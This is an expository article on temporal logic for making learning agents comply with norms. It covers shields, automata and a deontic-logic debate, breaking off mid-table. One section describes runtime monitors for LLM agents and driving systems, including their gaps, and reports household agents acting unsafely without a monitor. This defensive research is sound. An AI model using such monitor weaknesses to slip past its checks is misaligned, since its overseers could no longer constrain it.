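# Temporal logic for enforcing norms that restrict actions indirectly, and its limits for normative reasoning

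## Norms about outcomes and the language of temporal logic

A norm is a law, moral rule or social convention that requires, forbids or permits something. Some norms specify an action. "Do not drink while driving" forbids drinking, and to comply, a driver needs to know only whether she is driving. Other norms, such as "Reach the market before sunset", require an outcome without specifying the actions. This norm forbids a merchant to stop and cut wood if stopping would make her late, but allows it when she has enough time.

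Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how facts change over time. Computer scientists use it to specify what a program or machine must do (a lift door never opens between floors, every request eventually gets an answer), and more recently to constrain artificial agents that learn by trial and error. It suits the merchant's deadline well because a formula can describe the course of events the norm requires without mentioning any action. Engineers can then work out what an agent may do at each step with standard tools, such as automata that track progress through the formula and shields that block risky actions. Temporal logic suits other parts of normative reasoning less well, including permissions, exceptions and duties that arise from wrongdoing. These are studied in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, which developed separately and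 rests on different assumptions.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Philosophers call a norm about outcomes an "ought-to-be" and a norm about actions an "ought-to-do". The philosopher John Horty argued that an ought-to-do cannot be treated as a special case of an ought-to-be, with "you ought to swerve" meaning only "it ought to be the case that you swerve". *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) retells his example. An agent with five dollars can either keep the money or gamble it and end up with ten dollars or nothing. Suppose that "it ought to be that p" is true when p holds in the best of the possible futures. In the best future the agent has ten dollars, which only gambling can produce, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But it doesn't seem right to conclude that the agent ought to gamble,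 because gambling may also lead to the worst future, and without the odds there is no reason to prefer it to refraining.

Horty's remedy was to rank actions instead of futures. One action ranks above another if every future it might lead to is at least as good as every future the other might lead to, and the reverse does not hold. Neither gambling nor refraining ranks above the other, so no advice follows, which seems right.

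The merchant's deadline has the same gap. The norm divides futures into those where she arrives in time and those where she does not, but if a short cut might be flooded, that division alone does not determine which road she should take. Something must also connect outcomes with actions. In the models that researchers use for learning agents, this connection comes from probabilities, which Horty's gambler lacks.

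Not every desirable outcome is obligatory. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that people may prefer that the sun shines without holding that it should. One simple response is to restrict obligations to what an agent can control. Arriving before sunset meets this condition, at least for a merchant who sets out early enough.

### Obligation, permission and violation

The basic symbol of deontic logic is O. It attaches to a sentence and yields a new sentence, so that Op reads "it ought to be the case that p", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. A prohibition of p is an obligation of its negation, O(¬p). (Deontic logicians often write F for prohibition, but temporal logicians use the same letter for "eventually", so it is safer to spell the prohibition out.)

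Most norms apply only under some condition. The conditional obligation O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. The rule about red lights becomes O(stop|red_light), and the rule about drink becomes O(¬drink|driving). From O(p|q) and the fact q, one can usually infer the plain obligation Op, a step called factual detachment. Logicians commonly define O(p|q) by ranking possible worlds from better to worse, so that the obligation holds if p is true in the best worlds where q is true.

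Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted when no norm prohibits it, so weak permission of p given q is written ¬O(¬p|q). For example, a country with no law about whistling weakly permits it. Strong permission must be granted explicitly, and it typically makes an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply, as when a forest authority bans felling but allows each household to fell one tree.

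Norms differ from ordinary descriptions in that people can violate them without contradiction. One late evening makes "the merchant is always home by dark" false, but "the merchant ought always to be home by dark" remains true, which is why the late evening counts as a violation. Formally, a violation is a situation where Op and ¬p are both true.

Deontic logic borrowed much of its machinery from the logic of necessity. If p is necessary, then p is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes, but p can be obligatory without being true. In standard deontic logic, the simplest system, each possible world has a set of ideal alternatives, and Op ("p is obligatory") is true at a world when p is true in all of them. A world need not be among its own ideal alternatives, so its obligations can be violated. Each world does have at least one ideal alternative, however,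 so Op and O(¬p) can never both be true, which is awkward when real norms conflict.

Permissions differ in that someone permitted to enter a room can stay in the corridor without violating anything, as Neufeld (2023) notes in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Neufeld also raises an old philosophical worry about applying logic to norms. Logic deals with things that are true or false, but issuing a norm ("close the gate!") does not make a claim, so it is hard to see how the norm could be either. Neufeld adopts the usual response, which is to treat Op as a statement that p is obligatory. This statement can be true or false, and is still called a norm for brevity.

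### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into computer science in 1977. LTL describes traces, which are sequences of moments. At each moment, some basic facts hold and the rest do not. The language has names for the basic facts, the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"), and two primitive temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". Three other operators are abbreviations: Fφ stands for "true U φ", Gφ for ¬F¬φ, and φ R ψ for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

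| Formula | Reading | True at moment i when |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next φ | φ is true at moment i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some moment j ≥ i, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including j |
| Fφ | eventually φ | φ is true at some moment j ≥ i |
| Gφ | always φ | φ is true at every moment j ≥ i |
| φ R ψ | φ releases ψ | ψ is true at every moment from i up to and including the first at which φ is true, or at every moment if φ never is |

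A formula is true of a whole trace when it is true at moment 0. Here is a merchant's day in five moments.

| Moment | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | at_home |
| 1 | at_tree |
| 2 | at_danger, attack |
| 3 | at_market |
| 4 | at_market, sundown |

LTL assumes that traces never end, so suppose that the merchant stays at the market after dark and moment 4 repeats for ever.

The formula G ¬at_danger, "the merchant is never in danger", requires ¬at_danger at every moment. It is false of this trace because the merchant is in danger at moment 2. If there is a prohibition on entering dangerous places, however, it is still in force even though the merchant has broken it. This difference between the formula and the prohibition underlies a long dispute over whether any temporal formula can express obligation itself, as opposed to describing the traces on which someone meets it.

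The deadline takes a little more work. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give a general pattern for norms of this type, which for the market reads

G(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)).

The formula means that whenever the merchant is at home, the sun must stay up from then until she has reached the market. She is not at home at moments 1 to 4, so the conditional is automatically true there. She is at home at moment 0, so the part in brackets must hold then. It does, because she first reaches the market at moment 3, and ¬sundown is true at moments 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula is therefore true.

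If she spends one more moment at the tree, her later actions all shift by one moment, but the sun sets at the same time. She then arrives at moment 4, when sundown is already true. The release operator requires ¬sundown at the moment of arrival too, so the formula is false. The formula doesn't mention trees or cutting, but it rules out the second stop on this day and would allow it on a longer one.

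The deadline could also be written as ¬sundown U at_market, but this formula differs from the release version in two ways. It accepts an arrival at the very moment of sunset, since "until" constrains only the moments before arrival. It also requires the merchant to arrive at some point, whereas the release version would remain true if the sun never set and she wandered in the forest forever. The release version is reasonable for a norm with a deadline, because she has missed nothing until the deadline comes, but a legislator who wanted her to reach the market even if the sun never set would have to add F at_market.

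A variant called LTLf keeps the same syntax but evaluates formulas on finite traces. This is useful because many tasks end, including the practice runs of a learning agent. Most formulas mean much the same as before, and both verdicts on the merchant's original day are unchanged if the trace stops at moment 4. However, the last moment has no next moment, so Xφ is false there for every φ, and ¬X(true), which is never true in LTL, is true only at the last moment. Some combinations of operators also change meaning. For example, GF at_home requires the merchant to be at home infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only at the last moment on a finite one.

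*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) surveys several other temporal logics. Computation tree logic treats time as a tree of possible futures instead of a single line, and signal temporal logic handles quantities that vary over time, such as speed. Most work on norms for learning agents uses LTL or LTLf.

### Agents, policies and compliance

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and punishments which actions to take. The usual model of the environment that produces its traces is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each, the probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A labelled Markov decision process also has a function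 that assigns to each state the set of basic facts true in it, such as at_tree or sundown.

A policy specifies the agent's action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the setting most relevant to norms, the agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start and has to explore.

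Labels connect an agent's behavior to temporal logic. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states, and replacing each state with its labels gives a trace. Any LTL formula is either true or false of a given trace. If actions have uncertain effects, one policy can produce many different traces, so the policy satisfies a formula only with some probability.

Compliance with a norm is also a property of traces. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni define a state as violating O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is not. A trace violates O(p|q) if it contains at least one violating state, and otherwise it complies. The merchant's original day violates an unconditional prohibition on being in danger, because the merchant is in danger at moment 2, but it complies with a prohibition on being in danger after sundown.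 A trace on which q is never true complies with O(p|q) trivially, because none of its states can violate the norm.

This definition considers one moment at a time, which is enough for obligations that require p at the same moments as q. Neufeld and colleagues call these punctual and, following earlier work by Guido Governatori and others, distinguish them from two kinds of obligation with a deadline d. A maintenance obligation, written G(q → (d R p)), requires p to stay true from the moment q holds until d arrives. An achievement obligation, written G(q → (p R ¬d)), requires p to become true at least once before d. Reaching the market before sunset is an achievement obligation. One cannot tell from any single moment whether the merchant has met it, because at sunset one has to know whether she had been to the market earlier.

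The rule about drink raises a different difficulty, because drinking is an action and the labels of a state record only what is true in that state. A state labelled "driving" has the same labels whether or not the driver then takes a drink.

### The Merchant game

Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien built a small computer game to test how well learning agents can follow norms, and much of the evidence on the subject comes from this game. The agent is a merchant who starts at home and has to cross a forest to sell goods at a market on the far side. The forest is divided into cells, some with trees that yield wood and some with rocks that yield ore. The agent earns rewards for gathering wood and ore and for delivering them to the market.

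Some cells are dangerous because bandits attack the merchant there. She can end the attack by fighting, or by negotiating, which means unloading the goods she has gathered and giving them to the bandits. She can also try to escape, but she may take damage while the attack continues. In the published experiments, escape never works because its chance of failure is set to 1. Some of the more rewarding routes pass through dangerous cells, so a merchant who cares only about reward has a reason to enter them.

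Neufeld and colleagues introduced the first version, which has eight actions: four moves (north, south, east and west), fight, extract, pickup and unload. Gathering takes two steps. If the merchant performs extract in a cell labelled at_tree, the cell carries the label at_wood in the next state. If she then performs pickup, the labels at_collected and has_wood become true. Rocks and ore work the same way. Further labels record whether she is under attack (attacked) and whether her own cell or a neighbouring one contains a tree, wood, a rock, ore or danger (for example, at_danger or north_tree). She may not step straight back into the cell she just left, so she cannot move back and forth at the edge of the forest. The game is deterministic, so each policy produces exactly one trace.

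The later version by Neufeld and colleagues simplifies gathering, so that extract alone collects a resource, and penalises the merchant for unloading anywhere but at the market. It also adds the label sundown, which is needed to state the norm about sunset, and shortens attacked to attack. A subsequent paper by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is reinforcement learning with several objectives), keeps this set-up but defines labels for pairs of a state and an action. A label can then record both that the merchant is at a tree and that she is cutting it. This is necessary for a norm against felling, but not for one about reaching the market.

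## How a formula about outcomes becomes a limit on actions

The norm about sunset restricts the merchant's route only through the route's consequences, so a program that enforces the norm has to predict them. An engineer first writes the norm as a temporal formula. The program then turns the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with a model of the environment, and computes how likely each available action is to lead to a violation.

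### Formulas for three kinds of obligation

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives everyday examples of the two kinds of obligation with a deadline. A customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice has an achievement obligation. A customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account has a maintenance obligation, and violates it if the balance falls to zero on any of those days. A rule that a car's lights must be on whenever it is dark is punctual, in Neufeld and colleagues' terms.

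Each kind has a compliance specification, a temporal formula true of exactly the traces on which nobody violates the norm. The violation specification is its negation. In the table, q is the condition that triggers the obligation, p is what must hold, and d is the deadline.

| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(q → p) | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance until d | G(q → (d R p)) | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
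| Achievement before d | G(q → (p R ¬d)) | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

The right-hand column follows mechanically from the middle one by negation. "Not always" means "at some moment not", the negation of q → φ is q ∧ ¬φ, and the negation of φ R ψ is ¬φ U ¬ψ. For the market, the violation specification is F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)), which is true when the merchant is at home at some moment and does not get to the market between then and sunset.

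The formulas also settle details that ordinary wording leaves open, sometimes in ways the legislator did not intend. A merchant who is at home after dark violates the market norm at once, because sundown is already true and "until" requires no waiting. This is harmless in a game that starts in the morning and ends at the market. If she walked home every evening, the trigger would have to be at_home ∧ ¬sundown.

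The formulas omit other differences between deadlines. Governatori and colleagues point out that a customer who misses the date on an invoice still has to pay, whereas a wedding cake is of no use after the wedding. Both obligations have the same violation specification, F(q ∧ (¬p U d)), because it describes only how someone misses the deadline. Any duty that remains afterwards requires a further norm.

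### Violations that show in time

To prevent a violation, one must be able to recognise it at some finite time. On an infinite trace, a violation of the obligation to visit the market eventually, F at_market, cannot be recognised in this way. A merchant who has spent a year in the forest has not violated it, since she may still go tomorrow, and the same will be true next year. If she never goes, the trace violates the formula, but there is no moment at which an observer can say that she has broken it. On a finite trace, an observer can recognise the violation at the last moment, so an agent that knows when the trace will end has a deadline.

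Computer scientists call a property a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that already makes the violation unavoidable. For G ¬at_danger, this beginning ends when the merchant first enters a dangerous cell, and for the market norm it ends at sunset. All three kinds of obligation in the table are safety properties when p, q and d are facts about single moments.

A formula is guaranteed to express a safety property if its negations apply only to basic facts and its only temporal operators are X, G and R (release). In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues describe the safety fragment more loosely, as the formulas without U. That description includes F at_market, which is not a safety property, and seems to exclude formulas with R, which the paper does not define. The slip does not affect their experiments, where the formulas use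 only G and X.

### Tracking the norm with an automaton

An automaton reads a trace one moment at a time and changes state according to the facts it reads. For any LTLf formula, standard algorithms build an automaton that finishes in an accepting state exactly when the formula is true of the trace. The automaton for the market norm needs only three states, "not due", "due" and "violated", and it starts in "not due".

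| Current state | Facts at the next moment read | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Not due | at_home, before sundown | Due |
| Not due | at_home, after sundown | Violated |
| Not due | anything else | Not due |
| Due | after sundown | Violated |
| Due | at_market, before sundown | Not due |
| Due | anything else | Due |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

On the merchant's original day, the automaton moves to "due" when it reads at_home at moment 0. It stays in "due" while she is at the tree and during the attack, then returns to "not due" at moment 3, when she reaches the market in daylight. If she stays at the tree for one more moment, the automaton is still in "due" when it reads sundown at moment 4, so it moves permanently to "violated".

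The state "due" stores the only fact about the past that matters for the norm. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) does something similar with rules instead of an automaton. Its example is a rescue robot that must send a message after entering a room and before leaving it. Translating this norm into rules introduces an extra symbol, w, for "waiting". On entering, the robot must not leave, and it must either send the message or make w true. Whenever w is true, the same two requirements apply at the next step. The robot can therefore comply by checking one step at a time, which takes little computation.

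Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without lookahead can end up in a situation where its norms conflict. The merchant has a similar problem even with a single norm. Her first step along a road that is too long violates nothing, and by the time a violation is one step away, she may be unable to avoid it.

Looking further ahead requires a model of the environment. The usual construction, called a product, pairs each state s of the labelled Markov decision process with a state m of the automaton. Action a leads from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability Pr(s, a, s′) if the labels of s′ take the automaton from m to m′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The environment behaves as before, but each state now also records where the merchant stands with respect to the norm. The chance of a later violation depends only on the present pair and what she does next.

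One product can combine several norms, but each added norm can multiply the number of states. Five norms with three automaton states each multiply the number of environment states by up to 243. A single complicated formula can also make the product very large, because in the worst case the size of its automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Let V(s, m) be the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from (s, m). It is 1 if m is "violated", and 0 if the trace ends without a violation. For all other pairs,

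risk(s, m, a) = Σ Pr(s, a, s′) · V(s′, m′), summed over s′,

V(s, m) = the smallest risk(s, m, a) among the available actions.

When the day has a fixed length, a program can start at the end of it and work backwards.

### The merchant at the fork

Suppose two roads lead from the merchant's home to the market. The short road takes three moves, and the long road takes four and passes more trees. Each attempt to move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves her where she is. The sun sets after four attempts, so an arrival on the fourth is just in time. She chooses a road before her first attempt and cannot change it later.

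The state has to include the number of attempts left as well as her position, because otherwise the present state would not determine how soon the sun sets. Write A(n, k) for the probability that she arrives in time with n moves to go and k attempts left. A(0, k) is 1, and A(n, k) is 0 when n is greater than k. In all other cases,

A(n, k) = 0.9 · A(n − 1, k − 1) + 0.1 · A(n, k − 1).

| Moves to go | 1 attempt left | 2 attempts left | 3 attempts left | 4 attempts left |
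|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.972 | 0.9963 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9477 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6561 |

The short road leaves room for one failed attempt, so she arrives in time with probability 0.9477. On the long road every attempt must succeed, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The risks of violation are 0.0523 and 0.3439. A shield is a component that blocks actions too likely to lead to a violation. If its risk limit is 0.1, it blocks the long road at the fork, before she has taken a step, even though the norm mentions neither road.

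The same norm limits her actions differently depending on when the sun sets. If it sets after five attempts, she arrives in time by the long road with probability 0.9185, so the shield allows it. The limits also depend on what she can do later. If a failed first attempt left her at the fork, she could switch to the short road, and the risk of trying the long road first would fall from 0.3439 to 0.271. The calculation assumes that she acts as safely as possible after the choice being assessed.

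The tolerance of 0.1 does not come from the norm, so someone has to decide how much risk of violation is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.05 the shield would reject both roads, and with 0.35 it would accept both.

The ban on the long road is also not a norm in its own right. Governatori and colleagues make a similar point about a traveller who has to catch the last train to Rome at 22:05. She is not obliged to catch it, and "must" do so only because she wants to get to Rome and has no other way to get there. The merchant is obliged to reach the market before sunset, but avoiding the long road is only a way to be reasonably sure of doing so. If she takes the long road and still arrives before sunset, she has not violated any norm.

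In the Merchant game, where moves never fail, Neufeld and colleagues penalised violations during training, and their merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route that reached the market by sunset.

### Shields

Mohammed Alshiekh and others introduced shields for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome the model allows, and the shield disables every action that could let the environment cause a violation of the formula. Alshiekh and others prove that the shield enforces the formula and interferes no more than any other shield with the same guarantee. To build it, an engineer needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

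This kind of shield does not help at the fork, because four failures in a row are possible on either road, so neither guarantees that the merchant arrives in time. The shield works better for norms that an agent can be certain of keeping, such as staying out of dangerous cells on a map where a safe path exists and moves never fail.

Probabilistic shields accept some risk, which their designers have measured in two ways. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute limit θ, as in the sunset example. The shield allows an action if some policy can then stay safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. The horizon h must be long enough to reach the deadline. With h = 2, both of the merchant's roads would appear perfectly safe.

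An absolute limit can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the merchant's first attempt on the short road fails, she has three moves to go and three attempts left, and her risk rises to 0.271. Going on now exceeds the shield's limit, but stopping would certainly make her late. In such cases, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* allows actions that are almost as safe as the safest one available. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows only the safest action.

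The alternative is to compare actions with one another. The δ-shield of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. When δ is 1, only the safest action is allowed, and smaller values are more permissive. At the fork, the long road is allowed only if δ is at most 0.0523/0.3439, or about 0.15. Since the safest action is always allowed, the agent always has something it can do. However, a δ-shield can block actions whose risk is negligible. With δ = 0.5, it blocks an action with a risk of 0.002 if another has a risk of 0.0005.

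Neither method necessarily keeps the total risk within a chosen limit. If the merchant comes to two short cuts in turn, each with a 0.09 chance of making her late, and she could safely go round both, a shield with a limit of 0.1 allows the first because she could still go round the second. It then allows the second too. If she takes both, her total risk is 1 − 0.91² = 0.1719. The second short cut is acceptable only if she went round the first, so whether a shield should allow it depends on her history. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that the original shields and δ-shields both ignore history.

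Remembering the past does not fully solve the problem. The same paper proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive. In a variation on the merchant's journey, chance sends her north or south with equal probability, and each road has a short cut with a 0.15 risk of making her late. A policy that uses only one of the short cuts has a total risk of 0.075, while a policy that uses whichever she comes to has a risk of 0.15. To keep the total below 0.1, a shield has to block one of the short cuts, but it then interferes with the safe policy that uses only that one. Her history cannot help, because it does not show what she would have done on the other road.

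### Masks and policies that maximise compliance

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield lets the agent choose only from safe actions. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe default. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a variant in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

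Removing available actions like this is called action masking, and it does not always require a model of the environment. In pure-past action masking, which Giovanni Varricchione and others published in 2024, formulas about what has happened so far determine which actions are available, so the program needs only a record of the relevant facts. But the person who writes the formulas then has to look ahead. The rule "the long road is open only if at least five attempts remain" would enforce the market norm with the same tolerance as the shield, but its writer would have to do the calculation above to get the number five. A filter that checks only for immediate violations, like the normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues use for comparison, would let the merchant set out on the long road.

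An agent can also search the product for a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. Neufeld and colleagues call this the standard approach to learning under LTL formulas. Compliance is then the agent's goal, whereas with a shield it is a limit within which the agent pursues other goals. On the day with five attempts, the short road gets the merchant to the market in time with probability 0.9914 and the long road with probability 0.9185. An agent that maximises compliance takes the short road no matter how much wood grows along the long one, while a shielded agent may take the long road and collect the wood.

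| Method | What it needs to know about the environment | Result at the fork with four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original shield | Which outcomes each action can have | No road is guaranteed to comply |
| Probabilistic shield with a limit of 0.1 | The probabilities of those outcomes, at least where they affect the norm | Long road blocked |
| Action mask with hand-written rules | The facts so far; the rules' author supplies the rest | Depends on the rules |
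| Maximising the probability of satisfaction | The probabilities, or enough practice to learn a good policy without them | Short road chosen |

An agent that learns by practice will violate the norm while it learns. A shield can prevent this from the start, but only if its model is accurate. Suppose we know only that the chance of a failed move is between 0.05 and 0.2. The short road's risk is then between 0.014 and 0.181, so a shield built on the best case allows the road and one built on the worst case blocks it.

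*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* (2026) handles this uncertainty by learning the model from the agent's experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plans for the worst case. It combines a simplified model with an automaton for the norm and requires the risk bound to hold under every set of probabilities the uncertainty allows. It also proves that an agent that obeys the shield always has a permitted action.

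### Applications to language-model agents and vehicles

Rules of the form "do A before B" are among the easiest to enforce. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies them to customer-service language models that call software tools. One rule allows the agent to open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer and the customer owns that order. The paper's system, Agent-C, keeps a trace of all calls and their results. Whenever the model proposes a call, a logic solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the model must generate another call.

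Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline tasks. The share of behavior that conformed to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Perfect scores are expected from a system that blocks every violating call, and they hold only as far as the formulas capture the company's policy. The increase in tasks completed within the rules is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

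Agent-C does not need a model of the environment because its agents can always comply by not making a call. The merchant and a car in moving traffic cannot comply by standing still.

In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) therefore look ahead. In their system, a language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three combinations of speed and lane, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane". The system translates each combination into an LTLf formula. Accelerating becomes G(a > a_lim), where a is the car's acceleration and a_lim is a small threshold. Stopping becomes FG(in_standstill). The system can then add formulas for German traffic rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits.

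For each combination, the system computes the set of positions and speeds that the car could reach at each future step while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set becomes empty within the planning horizon, the system rejects the combination and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car carries out an emergency plan, usually braking. Like the original shield, this method checks what is possible without accounting for how likely it is.

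In one test, the car was behind another vehicle at a junction and the user told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o, the language model, ranked accelerating into the right lane first. The set of reachable states for that choice became empty 2.4 seconds ahead, because the vehicle in front would occupy all the remaining space. The second choice would also have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but could not satisfy the traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. So the car braked to a standstill under its emergency plan.

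Lin and colleagues also ran a motorway simulation, with 30 runs at each of three difficulty levels. They compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that learns from past experience but has no formal check. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes. Both versions of SanDRA in the table allow for every movement of the other vehicles that its assumptions permit.

| Driver | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance, out of 30 | Distance travelled in completed runs | Steps spent on emergency action |
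|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, checking for collisions only | 100% | 21.4 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, checking traffic rules as well | 100% | 27.7 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Avoiding collisions reduced the distance the car travelled only slightly, but obeying the traffic rules reduced it a good deal. Part of this reduction comes from the simulation, which often starts the car so close to the vehicle in front that it has to brake at once. The guarantee also depends on the predictions of how other vehicles will move. When the system considered only their most likely movements, the car still had a collision in one of 30 runs at this level, even with the traffic rules included. In a separate test, putting the rules into the language model's instructions made its first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, so this could not replace checking the rules.

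*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. One of its rules requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a light turning green, if nothing with priority is in the way. The automaton for this rule starts counting down from 100 when the light turns green, falls by one every tenth of a second, and returns to its idle state if the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the automaton enters a violation state and stays there. The deadline thus turns "eventually moves" into a safety property.

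ProbGuard combines this automaton with a Markov chain learned from recordings of the agent. The chain has probabilities of moving between states but no actions, so ProbGuard predicts what the agent will probably do and does not compare the agent's options. It intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. If the merchant chose each road half the time, ProbGuard would put her chance of arriving in time at about 0.80. With a threshold above that, it could raise an alarm at the fork, but it could not identify which road she should take.

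In seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation, a threshold of 0.3 gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, and it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds but raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the longer warnings are of little use.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested a household agent in a simulated home. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With a threshold of 0.9 and an instruction to reconsider after each alarm, unsafe behavior fell to 14.07% and task completion to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at each alarm reduced unsafe behavior to 2.60%, but also reduced task completion to 10.42%.

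These predictions are based on 30 recordings for each scenario or task. To be 95% confident that the estimated probability of violation is within 0.1 of the true one, Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 recordings for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the chosen facts capturing everything in the agent's past that affects what it does next.

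## Whether an obligation can be translated into a temporal operator

The formula G(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)) is true of exactly those days when the merchant keeps the norm about sunset, which is all a shield requires. It is less clear whether any temporal formula can mean the same as the obligation O(p|q). Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly using one small example from data protection law.

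The argument arose from companies' need to show that their procedures comply with regulations, which software can check only if someone has written the regulations in a formal language. In *On the Formal Specification of Regulatory Compliance*, Elgammal, Turetken and colleagues (2011) compared LTL, computation tree logic, and Formal Contract Language, which combines deontic logic with rules that allow exceptions. They tried to write seven rules for a bank's loan process in each language. Each could express four of the seven, counting a version of Formal Contract Language with time stamps. Only Formal Contract Language could handle a rule that permits a junior clerk to check a customer's credit when two earlier safeguards have failed, because the other two languages lack a notion of permission. Elgammal and colleagues still preferred temporal logic overall.

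Another of the bank's rules was that a customer "can check the status of her loan request infinitely often" until the bank notifies her. Elgammal and colleagues treated this in LTL as a requirement that an event that is always available occur infinitely often. Under that reading, a customer who never checked on her loan request would break the rule.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, made a general case against translating norms into LTL. If a prohibition of A lasts for the whole trace, people comply when A never happens, so the most natural translation is G¬A. Weak permission of A is the absence of that prohibition, so it becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA, "A eventually happens". But people often have permission to do things they never do.

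FA is also the natural translation of an achievement obligation to do A, so "you may pay" and "you must pay at some point" become the same formula. Governatori agreed that this was a fair objection to using F for permissions. He replied that if F is unsuitable, LTL cannot represent permissions at all, and a language without permissions cannot represent most real law.

Violations cause another difficulty. A violated prohibition, O(¬A) ∧ A, is consistent in deontic logic, but its temporal version, G¬A ∧ A, is a contradiction because G¬A requires A to be false now as well as later.

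### The Privacy Act

To show that these difficulties lead to wrong legal verdicts, Governatori invented a Privacy Act, loosely based on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

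The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose that a firm without a court order collects both kinds, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The firm therefore lacked the permission that section 3 requires, and its collection of medical information was illegal.

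Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. A first attempt to write the Act in LTL fails because a firm with a court order would be subject to both G¬A (the prohibition) and FA (the permission), which contradict each other. Governatori removed this contradiction by adding the exception to the rule's condition, so that A is prohibited only when C is false.

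He also added a connective, ⊗, for compensation, in which a second obligation makes up for violating the first. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. In standard LTL this is Gφ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ Fψ). The Act then becomes four formulas.

| | Formula | Norm it should express | What it requires of a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, do not collect personal information; destroying it compensates | With no order, the firm never collects personal information, or it does and destroys it then or later |
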